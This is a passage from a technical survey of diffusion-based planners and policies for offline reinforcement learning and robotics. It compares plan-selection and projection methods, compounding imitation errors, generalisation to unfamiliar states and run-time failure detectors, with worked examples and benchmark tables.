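Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. The AntMaze decline with 500 candidates came mainly from one dataset, where the score fell from 80.8 to 62.2, far more than scores varied between training runs. The kitchen scores varied more, so the decline there is less certain.

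In the largest Maze2D maze, selecting from 500 candidates tended to favor out-of-distribution plans with inflated values, yet the average return rose slightly, from 197.6 to 201.8. One possible reason is that a robot that replans at every step may never reach the part of a plan that goes through a wall.

### Changing the starting noise

Ki and colleagues propose Prior Guidance to get the benefit of selection while generating only one plan. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise $x_K$ determines the finished plan $h(x_K)$, and some starting noise leads to better plans. Prior Guidance leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a small network to output, for each state, the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian from which to draw $x_K$.

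The new network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(h(x_K))\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\,\|\,p_\psi\big),$$

where $V$ is the critic's value for the plan and $p_\psi$ is the learned Gaussian. The penalty has a simple formula because both distributions are Gaussian. If $h$ is one-to-one, it also equals the KL divergence between the unguided and the new distribution of plans, which nobody could otherwise calculate for a diffusion model. With the 20 denoising steps used in practice, $h$ is only approximately one-to-one.

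A second critic learns to predict a plan's value directly from its starting noise, which avoids backpropagating through the whole sampler during training. Using this critic hardly changed the scores. Prior Guidance averaged 84.6 on the running and hopping tasks, 81.3 on the kitchen tasks, 83.4 in AntMaze and 164.6 in Maze2D. In every row above, it at least matched the score achieved with the best number of candidates.

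Manifold deviation seems less likely than with reward-gradient guidance, because nothing pushes the sample during denoising. But the critic can still be wrong. If some starting noise leads to an impossible plan that the critic overrates, training favours that noise, and only the penalty counteracts this. Ki and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 50, so the penalty's strength varied greatly.

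### Pulling half-finished plans towards recorded ones

In 2023, Lee, Kim and Choi introduced the restoration gap, a test for implausible plans. It adds noise to a finished plan, denoises it again and measures how far the result is from the original. Suppose the added noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the denoiser is perfect for the earlier two-point dataset. An action of 0 always ends at −1 or +1, so its gap is 1. An action of +1 returns to +1 about 98% of the time, so its average gap is about 0.05.

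Restoration gap guidance (RGG) trains a network to predict this gap and steers plans towards lower values. The correction relies on another learned gradient and, as Lee and Choi note, needs careful tuning. The test can also miss errors that the diffusion model makes consistently. For example, if the model has blended two roads across a thin wall, it may restore a plan through the wall almost unchanged, so the gap would be small.

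LoMAP, the method in Lee and Choi's paper on manifold-aware planning, uses recorded trajectories for the correction instead. After a guided denoising step, it does the following:

1. Estimate the clean plan $\hat{x}_0$ from the half-finished one.
2. Find the 5, 10 or 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths.
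3. Add noise to those trajectories until they match the current noise level.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most, keeping enough directions to account for 99% of the variance.
5. Replace the half-finished plan with its projection onto those directions, $x \leftarrow U U^\top x$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions.

LoMAP requires no training, but the dataset must be available while the robot runs, and every correction requires searching it. To save time, Lee and Choi group the recordings into clusters and search only the nearest ones. They also skip the projection in the early stages, which can improve the results as well.

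One possible reason early projection doesn't help is that it removes almost all of a noisy plan. A plan in the larger mazes has 256 steps with six numbers each, or 1,536 numbers, while 20 neighbours supply at most 20 directions. At high noise the neighbours are almost pure noise, so the directions are nearly random, and projecting onto them keeps only about 1% of the plan's squared length. At lower noise the directions reflect real routes, but the projection still removes most of the noise that the plan should contain, so the network's next input is cleaner than any it was trained on at that noise level. The reported gains are experimental results and don't rest on a guarantee that projected samples remain typical.

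### How well projection works

Lee and Choi tested whether plans went through maze walls when given only a start and a goal. They drew several plans for each start–goal pair and counted the pair as failed if even one plan crossed a wall. A failure rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the plans were impossible. These are the rates in the largest maze:

| Plans drawn per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with LoMAP |
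|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 62% | 35% |
| 30 | 66% | 38% |

If every plan had the same independent chance of crossing a wall, the rate for Diffuser would rise from 50% at 10 plans to 88% at 30, and the rate for LoMAP from 35% to 73%. Both rates rose much less, and LoMAP's barely rose, so the failures must be concentrated in certain pairs. Projection seems to remove many occasional failures, but plans still regularly cross walls in about a third of the pairs, perhaps because few recordings connect those places.

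LoMAP still did better than a method that had explicit information about the walls. That method represented the walls as groups of spheres and used a gradient to push plans out of them, but such a gradient can push a plan out of the wrong side of a wall. The method's failure rate at 30 plans was 61%.

In the running and hopping tasks, Lee and Choi used the simulator to check whether each planned action would lead to the planned next state. LoMAP reduced the average squared error on all nine datasets by 8% to 39%, so most of the error remained. This is still good evidence of better plans, because the check uses the true dynamics rather than similarity to the dataset.

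Returns improved much more in AntMaze, where LoMAP raised Diffuser's average from 13.3 to 34.2 and Hierarchical Diffuser's from 55.3 to 86.7. Pictures of Hierarchical Diffuser's coarse plans show many passing through walls before the correction and few afterwards.

The second gain partly reflects a weak baseline. In Lee and Choi's comparison, Hierarchical Diffuser scored 46.0 without LoMAP and 82.0 with it on one large-maze dataset. But Lu and colleagues list a published score of 83.6 for Hierarchical Diffuser on that dataset without any projection. On a medium-maze dataset, Lee and Choi's scores were 78.7 without LoMAP and 98.0 with it, while the published score was 88.7. LoMAP probably improves on a well-trained hierarchical planner, but by less than 31 points.

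### What projection does to a valid new route

Projection can damage a plan that joins two recordings. Suppose Anna always drives east through a crossroads and Ben always drives north through it, both at the same steady speed. With the crossroads at the origin and time running from −1 to 1, Anna's position at time $t$ is $(t, 0)$ and Ben's is $(0, t)$. A valid new route follows Anna to the crossroads and then follows Ben north.

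If these are the only neighbours and there is no noise, the projection of the new route onto the two recordings is half of Anna's trip plus half of Ben's, which gives the position $(t/2,\, t/2)$. This diagonal line touches the roads only at the crossroads, so the projection has turned a valid route into one through the surrounding buildings. Later denoising steps might repair the route, but the projection itself moves it off the roads.

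With more varied recordings, some neighbours would already contain the turn, and the projection could keep it. Maze2D's recordings are varied in this way because its goals are random. The risk of losing the turn is greatest where planners most need to join recordings.

Lee and Choi give some evidence that LoMAP can preserve unusual routes. They added guidance that pushed Diffuser towards plans it rarely generates. This produced valid shortcuts, but also some plans that went through walls. With LoMAP, the plans still took a range of routes, and none of the examples shown crossed a wall. But Lee and Choi acknowledge that staying near the data may restrict new behaviour, and they leave tests on OGBench's joining tasks to future work.

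A subspace can also contain impossible plans. If one neighbour passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes through the obstacle but still lies in the subspace, so the projection does not change it.

### Rejecting plans the robot can't carry out

The critic in best-of-many selection has to judge whether a plan is desirable and, implicitly, whether it is possible. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, separate the two with a method called SAGE. (The lead author, Yuan Lu, is not the Lu of the 6,000-model study, but the two papers share two authors.)

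SAGE first trains two networks without using rewards. The first is an encoder that turns each state into a list of 256 numbers, $z$. It learns to predict the encoding of a state up to five steps ahead from a partly masked window of 16 states, and so learns which states tend to follow one another. The second network, $f$, then learns to predict the next encoding from the current encoding and action.

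For each candidate plan, SAGE compares this prediction with the state that the plan says comes next. The average mismatch over the first $K$ transitions is called the energy:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert f(z_i, a_i) - z_{i+1}\big\rVert_1 .$$

If the planner generates only states, the inverse model supplies the actions. SAGE discards the 20% of candidates with the highest energy. From the rest, it executes the one with the highest $J - 0.1E$, where $J$ is the critic's rating and $E$ is the energy. The main experiments use $K = 10$ and 50 candidates. These settings were chosen from recorded data and kept the same for every task, so someone without a simulator could use the same procedure. The extra checks increased running time by 6.8%.

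To test the energy, Yuan Lu and colleagues shuffled the actions within a short stretch of a recorded trajectory. The energy rose sharply there and stayed low elsewhere. A randomly chosen shuffled transition had higher energy than a randomly chosen intact one 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the tasks. In a related test, simpler models that predicted the next state directly averaged 88%, although in Maze2D even a linear model reached 99%.

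Shuffled actions are probably easier to detect than a planner's mistakes, because a shuffled action is unrelated to the next state, while the inverse model picks an action to fit the planned transition. A plan can also go through a wall at normal speed, in small steps that look like ordinary movement. Pictures from Maze2D with 500 candidates show SAGE removing plans of this kind that ordinary selection chose, but there is no count of how many it missed.

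SAGE improved the average score in all four groups of tasks. Small differences between these methods are hard to interpret, because three implementations of the same selection method gave different results in the table.

| Tasks | Selection, original | Selection, Ki and colleagues | Selection, SAGE comparison | Prior Guidance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | 83.5 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
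| Franka Kitchen | 83.8 | 74.8 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 85.6 |
| AntMaze | 83.2 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 84.5 |
| Maze2D | 163.6 | 158.5 | 161.6 | 164.6 | 163.1 |

Across all 18 datasets, SAGE scored 2.1 points higher than its own baseline (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.8), though the Maze2D gain could be due to chance. The interval reflects variation between test episodes but not between training runs, and the kitchen scores for plain selection range over nine points. The evidence supports a small improvement for little extra computation, but doesn't establish that SAGE is better than Prior Guidance. On kitchen, Prior Guidance scores 6.5 points higher than its own baseline but lower than the original planner.

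A stricter check doesn't always help. Discarding too many candidates removes good plans, and a heavy penalty favours plans that are merely easy to predict, such as standing still, which may be feasible but useless.

### Turning the plan into an action

Even a feasible plan leaves a choice, because several actions may lead to the planned next state. An inverse model trained on recordings prefers whichever action was common. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, replace that preference with one from a diffusion policy trained with a critic. For a planned next state $s'$, their target is

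$$p^*(a \mid s, s') \;\propto\; p(a \mid s, s')\,\frac{\pi_Q(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

where $p(a \mid s, s')$ is the inverse model and $\pi_Q$ is the critic-trained policy.

Suppose the recorded drivers accelerated gently 90% of the time and hard 10% of the time, and hard acceleration was half as likely as gentle acceleration to lead to the planned state. The inverse model chooses hard acceleration about 5% of the time. If the critic-trained policy chooses it 70% of the time, the plan lowers that share to 54% under the combined rule.

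One version of DPDP combines the models' scores during sampling, and another trains a single network to approximate the result. Both raised the base planner's average return on the running and hopping tasks, in AntMaze and in Maze2D. In the two maze domains, they also beat the critic-trained policy.

DPDP can improve a planner without improving its plans, but its last step reintroduces the action critic's errors. The ratio $\pi_Q/\beta$ can be very large for an action that is rare in the data, and An and Zhou rely on the two policies having roughly the same support. The formula also requires the planned state to be reachable. If no recorded behaviour could lead there, there is no correct action for the inverse model to output, and its output is an extrapolation.

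### Failures that remain

A plan can be feasible, close to the data and still a bad choice. An and Zhou point out that a high-return plan shows only one possible future, whereas the value of an action depends on all its possible outcomes. In the earlier example, the robot chooses between a safe return of 6 and a one-in-ten chance of 10. If half the unguided plans include the risky action, 5% of all unguided plans show it succeeding. A set of 50 candidates has a 92% chance of including at least one such plan. When it does, a critic that accurately rates the future shown in each plan will score a successful risky plan highest, and the robot will take the risky action.

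LoMAP wouldn't correct that plan, because the recordings include lucky trajectories. Prior Guidance would learn to generate it more often. SAGE might reject it if the lucky outcome came within the first ten steps, since its predictor would predict the usual result, but it wouldn't detect luck that came later. An accurate action critic, as in DPDP, would score the safe action higher, although the plan might still steer the actions towards the lucky outcome.

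None of these methods can refuse to act. Selection always returns one of its candidates, even if all of them go through a wall. SAGE discards 10 plans out of 50, whether none or all of them are impossible. If 25 are impossible, at least 15 of those remain, and the small energy penalty has to outweigh any advantage they have in the critic's ratings to keep SAGE from choosing one. LoMAP always finds the nearest recorded trajectories, however far away they are.

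The checks are also limited by the same gaps in the data as the planner. In the earlier example of two roads with a thin wall between them, there is no more evidence of the wall available to SAGE's predictor or the inverse model than to the diffusion model. Drawing more plans or comparing them with more neighbours doesn't add any. When the robot starts from a state unlike any in the recordings, all the candidate plans and the scores used to rank them are extrapolations.

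## States the dataset never covered

A policy can keep its actions close to recorded ones and still be unreliable, because an action that is common in the data can be a bad mistake in a state the data lacks. A robot in use meets such states when its own actions lead there or when its surroundings have changed. The out-of-distribution (OOD) rates given earlier describe actions in recorded states, so they don't measure this risk.

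Suppose every recorded driver stays within half a metre of the centre of the lane, and a learned policy drifts two metres to the side. The behaviour policy's distribution there is

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s)},$$

which is 0/0 if the state never occurs, just like the distribution of trajectories for a return that never occurs. Human drivers would presumably steer back, but nothing in the recordings shows it. Two networks can fit the data equally well and steer in opposite directions.

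States missing from the dataset seem to lower return a good deal in practice. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depends less on the critic than on how the policy is derived from it and how well that policy generalises in use.

### How small departures accumulate

Each action affects the states that follow, so small risks add up over a run. If every step has an independent 1% chance of leaving the covered states, a run of 200 steps stays inside them with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so about 87% of runs leave at least once. At 0.1% per step, about 18% still do. The consequences depend on whether the policy can return to the covered states.

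Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon $H$, the number of steps in the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The expert always takes the same action in a given state, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in each state the expert visits. In the worst case, the learner earns nothing from its first error onwards. An error at step $t$ then costs $H-t+1$, so the average loss is

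$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\lesssim\; \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$, the loss is about 2.0 over 200 steps and 7.9 over 400, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the losses would be 0.02 and 0.04.

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given and does not account for how much data the learner needs to reach it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a single recorded trajectory is enough for perfect imitation.

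Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the loss often need not grow quadratically with the horizon. They proved that it grows only linearly if the expert is deterministic, one network that can represent the expert handles every time step, and training maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions. In experiments with Walker2d, the imitator's shortfall, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length of the run. For an expert who acts partly at random, however, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Diffusion policies are appealing largely because they can imitate varied recordings, so the linear bound may not apply to them.

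When actions are continuous, a policy almost never matches the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the policy's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that look harmless.

For example, suppose an expert keeps a cart at position 0, where it needs no push. Without a push, a spring moves the cart from $x$ to $0.9x$ in one step. The recordings show only $x = 0$, so they don't show how to respond elsewhere. A learned policy that pushes by $0.2x + 0.001$ is wrong by 0.001 on the recordings, but it moves the cart from $x$ to $1.1x + 0.001$. If the cart starts at 0, it is at about 138 after 100 steps.

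The simplest form of the exponential result assumes that a policy's randomness is the same in every state, so it does not cover diffusion policies. Under a more general form, which allows policies that choose between several distinct actions, the error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with extra data than the error on recorded states does.

### Executing several actions at a time

Many diffusion policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and execute several of them before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially over a run if the system is stable, meaning that deviations die away under any fixed sequence of actions. With long enough chunks, the error over a whole run is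 at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, regardless of the run's length. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

The cart is stable in this sense. Suppose the policy outputs ten pushes at once and expects the deviation to shrink by 20% per step. It then plans pushes of $0.2x$, $0.16x$, $0.128x$ and so on, each with the same error of 0.001. If the cart executes all ten, the spring has time to act, so a deviation of $x$ becomes about $0.83x + 0.0065$ and the deviation never exceeds 0.05. If the policy predicts ten pushes but replans after the first, every step again multiplies the deviation by 1.1.

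Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool. With 100 expert recordings, executing slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate, while the number of actions the policy predicted mattered less.

This can be true even though Clark and Shkurti found that frequent replanning helps planners join recorded pieces. Replanning lets a policy use new information. A robot that executes ten actions without taking a new observation will miss a cup that someone moves in the meantime. But replanning also gives the policy more opportunities to respond badly to its own deviations.

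Robot arms are often stable because a separate controller moves the gripper to whatever position the policy requests. A hopping robot has no such protection, and a fixed sequence of motor commands will soon tip it over. For unstable systems, no method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can rule out exponential error growth in the worst case.

### Recorded actions for unrecorded scenes

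He and colleagues, who compared a diffusion policy with a lookup table, also tested the policy on scenes far outside its training data. The cup-grasping robot had one camera on its wrist and another that showed the whole scene. In the most extreme tests, the researchers replaced the second camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced a movement that closely matched one of the 30 recordings. It did the same when they gradually moved the cup out of the second camera's view.

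When shown unfamiliar images, the policy tended to replay one or two particular recordings. Across seven altered scenes with the cup in a position from the training data, it replayed the correct recording in five and a wrong one in two. A wrong recording sends the gripper to a place where there is no cup, but comparing the movement with the recorded actions would not reveal the error.

The tests covered only one small task, but they show that a policy's action can almost exactly match actions in the dataset even when the state is nothing like any recorded there. The nearest-neighbour test described earlier could miss such a failure, because even the nearest recorded states may not be close to the current one.

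### Training the network to keep track of the state

Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same problem in a small artificial task and proposed an early remedy. States and actions are both points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Correct actions cluster in two opposite corners, and the state's quadrant determines which two. All the training states came from a central square covering 0.25% of the area. Outside it, an ordinary diffusion policy still generated the kinds of action found in the data, but its actions did not depend on the state's quadrant.

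Their method, SRDP (state reconstruction for diffusion policies), adds a second output to the network. The first layers process the noisy action, the noise level and the state. One output then predicts the noise as usual, and the other has to reproduce the state. The imitation loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon \rVert^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s - \hat s \rVert^2\big],$$

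where $\hat\epsilon$ and $\hat s$ are the two outputs and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. The network can no longer discard the state in its first layers. For continuing tasks, the full method also includes the critic term from Diffusion-QL.

SRDP learned to distinguish the quadrants, although it produced only one of the two correct clusters in each. Ada and colleagues also measured the distance between the generated and correct actions, using a slightly larger training square. After 20,000 training iterations, the distance was 0.44 with $\lambda = 1$ and 1.63 for the same network with $\lambda = 0$, so the improvement came from reconstructing the state. In a version of the task on a real robot arm, the corresponding distances were 0.07 and 0.28.

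The task suits this remedy unusually well because the rule that holds near the centre also holds out to the edges, so a network that tracks the state and extends the rule will act correctly there. But in a building, a policy that extends its rule for steering down a corridor could steer into a wall.

Ada and colleagues ran a harder test in a maze, using a dataset with the recordings around three places removed, including the goal. SRDP scored 35.0 and Diffusion-QL 13.1, but the standard deviations over five training runs were 28.2 and 15.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of the missing data is much clearer, since the two methods scored 203.6 and 189.1 on the standard dataset for the large maze.

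Later work has tried other ways to help a policy generalise. *LLM-Driven Policy Diffusion* (2025) gives the policy a written description of the task and reports that it adapts better to unseen states. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to regularise a diffusion policy.

*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) is one of the few papers that directly measure how policies act in unfamiliar states. It trained policies on HalfCheetah data from a partly trained agent, then compared their actions with an expert's in states that only the expert tended to reach. On a scale where motor commands run from −1 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.462 for Diffusion-QL and 0.458 for a policy that uses flow matching in a single step. With the more varied medium-replay data, the errors were 0.582 and 0.560. The differences between the two policies are small compared with their errors.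 The measure is imperfect because an action can differ from the expert's and still be good.

### Robot policies in front of a mirror

A mirror changes what a robot sees without changing how it should move. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) used mirrors to test five robot policies in simulation on eight tasks, including stacking blocks, inserting tubes and folding clothes. Each policy started from the same positions under four conditions: no mirror, one upright mirror, two upright mirrors, and a reflective tabletop. Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 model, made 40 attempts under each condition, and the other policies made 120. The table gives success rates in percent.

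| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests of WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with matte panels of the same shape. In matched attempts with one surface, WALL-OSS failed only with the mirror 9 times and only with the panel 4 times. It follows that the panel lowered its success rate from 67.5% to about 26%, close to the 21.7% with the mirror, so the reflection explains little of the drop with the mirror. The reflection mattered much more with two surfaces, where WALL-OSS had 25 mirror-only failures and 2 panel-only failures, and Awomo-0.5 had 42 and 3.

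The mirrored tabletop is a cleaner test because it adds no obstacle. On three grasping tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of attempts, the gripper closed and lifted with no target object inside it, which never happened on the ordinary table. The same policy could do these tasks from the same starting positions, so it was capable of the right movements but failed to match them to the scene.

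Liu and colleagues also tested two policies on a real robot arm, with 40 attempts per condition. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 77.5% without a mirror to 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop. For FastWAM, the rates were 60%, 30% and 10%. Both policies stacked blocks in 80% of attempts on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

Of these seven systems, $\pi_{0.5}$ generates its actions by flow matching, like the related $\pi^*_{0.6}$ described earlier. Astra instead requests gripper positions through a software tool, and a conventional motion planner works out how to reach them. The benchmark groups policies by their inputs and by what they predict, not by how they generate actions, so it can't show whether diffusion makes a policy more or less sensitive to mirrors. Astra's smaller losses also can't be compared fairly with those of the other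 policies, because the policies had different limits on how long they could keep trying.

More ordinary changes also cause failures. Liu and colleagues cite LIBERO-Plus, another 2026 benchmark, as showing large drops in performance when the camera angle, lighting or background changes. Rearranging the objects lowered success in the simulated tests of *DistAL* described earlier.

### Broader data, human corrections and practice

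Recording more situations is the most direct remedy. It requires access to the system again, but nobody has to run an unfinished policy. Synthetic data can sometimes replace new recordings. *MirrorDuo* (2026) creates a reflected copy of each demonstration, so a robot trained on one side of a workspace also gets examples for the other side. The copies are imperfect because the robot isn't symmetric. From close up, only the wrist and gripper look wrong, but in a wider view the elbow and shoulder do too.

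Ordinary expert recordings contain little data on recovery, because experts seldom make the mistakes a learner needs to recover from. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose adding random noise to the expert's actions during execution and recording the actions the expert intended. In the cart example, the noise would push the cart slightly away from 0, and the recordings would show that the expert doesn't push it further. This would rule out the faulty $0.2x$ response.

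One method that adds noise while recording an expert keeps some recordings free of it, because training only on disturbed runs can leave a lasting error. On the HalfCheetah benchmark, enough noise improved imitation about as much as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. Noise of this kind mainly covers states near the expert's usual path, so it helps with accumulating errors but wouldn't prepare a robot for something absent from its data, such as a mirror. It also requires control over how the recordings are made, so it can be used with a robot arm in a laboratory but not with patients' doses in a hospital.

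Human corrections can cover the states that a particular policy reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the best-known method, DAgger. The current policy acts, an expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy is trained again on the enlarged dataset. The original tests included steering in a racing game.

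The benefit depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Foster and colleagues write $\mu$ for the largest loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and DAgger's error bound is proportional to $\mu H$. If a driver can easily recover from any single bad turn of the wheel, $\mu$ is small and the bound grows linearly with the horizon $H$. But $\mu$ can be as large as $H$ when one bad turn can send the car over a cliff, which makes the bound quadratic again. Collecting corrections also requires running a flawed policy, which the offline setting was meant to avoid.

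Online fine-tuning lets the policy learn from the rewards of its own attempts. The policy can discover that an overrated action fails, and can improve on both the expert and the recordings. But this requires a way to score each attempt and an environment where failures do little harm. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ combined such practice with human corrections, which was feasible because a badly folded box does very little harm. Where a single failure could injure someone, the first attempts would need a simulator or close supervision, and a simulator can also omit the states that matter.

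## Detecting failures and limiting risk in deployment

No dataset covers everything a deployed robot may meet, so the operator has to plan for failures. A monitor can raise an alarm while the robot runs, and hard limits can keep the robot away from known dangers. But both rely on assumptions that tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, when the operator needs these safeguards most.

### Signals of trouble

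A run-time detector computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors are trained only on successful runs, because failures are hard to collect and too varied to list in advance.

Some detectors score how unusual the robot's observations are. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fitted a flow-matching model that turns observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The model tends to map unfamiliar observations far from the centre of the Gaussian, so the squared distance from the centre serves as the score.

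An unfamiliar observation doesn't always lead to failure, though. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion policy to close a box with two simulated mobile robots, then changed the box's dimensions. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared image features with those from normal runs raised an alarm in all of these successful runs.

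Agia and colleagues' own detector scores the actions instead. If a policy executes only part of each action chunk before it predicts the next, successive chunks overlap in time. At each prediction, the detector draws a batch of chunks and measures how much their distribution over the overlap has changed since the previous prediction. It adds up these changes during the run, so a policy that keeps switching between left and right soon gets a high score. With the altered boxes, one version caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 7% of successes. However, drawing the samples is slow. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score.

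A policy can also fail while its actions stay consistent. In tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted off task, the consistency score caught only 44% of failures. It would probably also miss the cup-grasping robot described earlier, which replayed one recording when its camera image showed a cat. Agia and colleagues' system, Sentinel, therefore combines the score with a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the task is progressing. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

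*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) computes the policy's own training loss on a generated action sequence, averaged over many noise levels. In most of the paper's tasks, the robot hands control to an expert if this loss exceeds the 99th percentile of the training losses twice in a row. The method resembles the restoration gap and DOSER's test for unfamiliar actions, and like them it can miss a mistake that the network has learned consistently.

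Lee and colleagues tested the loss on simulated policies that succeeded roughly half the time:

| Task | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 23% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 83% | 8% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, two experts | 100% | 48% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 18% |

The two experts turned the block in opposite directions, so the policy had two good ways to proceed. This may have made false alarms more likely, but that test also used the 90th percentile as its threshold, which would raise the false alarm rate by itself.

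### Uncertainty or a legitimate choice

At an obstacle, half the sampled actions may go left and half right even though the policy has learned both routes perfectly. A detector that measures only how far apart the samples are would raise a false alarm.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIPER, a method that measures the entropy of the sampled actions instead. Entropy is low when the samples cluster around a few distinct options and high when they scatter. FIPER also scores each observation by the error of a network trained to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. This error is low on familiar observations and tends to be high on new ones. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so an unfamiliar scene does not trigger one if the sampled actions still cluster.

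*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares two separately fine-tuned copies of a policy. Both copies receive the same half-denoised action, and the score is the weighted squared difference between the velocities they predict. If both have learned the same two routes, their predictions agree even when their finished actions vary widely. Across a simulated pushing task, a large simulated benchmark and three real tasks, this method had a balanced accuracy of 72%, against 64% for Xu and colleagues' score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The method correctly left 81% of successes unflagged, against 58% for Xu and colleagues' score, but these figures imply that it caught only about 63% of failures.

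Other recent methods aim to reduce the computation needed. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, look at the path from noise to action in a single denoising run. If only one action is possible, the path of an ideal flow-matching model is a straight line at constant speed, so a bend indicates uncertainty. But the path also bends when there is a choice between valid actions. In the two-point example, a sample that starts near 0 first moves towards the average of the two actions, then turns towards −1 or +1.

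*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) found that detectors that sample many actions or repeatedly compute the denoising loss were too slow for real-time use with large robot policies. Its method compares each action chunk with the next and separately checks whether the network's internal features look unusual. It smooths the comparison over time because a policy sometimes changes its plan in successful runs too. *ActProbe* (2026) also needs only one generated chunk at a time, and uses that chunk's size and its consistency with the previous one. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing et al., 2026) predicts where a proposed action will lead before the robot executes it, but its detector needs recordings of failures as well as successes.

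### How many failures the detectors catch

The most detailed recent test is in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). In simulation, the monitored policies picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. On a real robot, they pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt. The policies were not diffusion models, but the detector uses flow matching. It learns which camera view normally follows the last few views and the commanded movements, then scores how much the actual view differs from the expected one.

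| Detector | Tests | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | A real mobile robot pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds into the run |
| FIPER | Five tasks, two of them on real robots | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| Surgical detector, wrist camera | Four tasks, two of them on a real robot | 306 of 320 | 2 of 80 | 0.98 seconds after the failure began |

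Sentinel's perfect detection rate is based on only ten failures. A detector that misses a quarter of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

The alarm times are not comparable either. Sentinel and FIPER count any alarm in a run that later fails as a detection, even if nothing had gone wrong when the alarm was raised. A detector that raised alarms at random in 35% of runs would therefore be credited with detecting 35% of failures. Huang and colleagues use a stricter test, counting only alarms raised after people judged that the failure had begun. But those alarms come about a second after the failure begins, and an instrument moving at one centimetre per second travels about a centimetre in that time.

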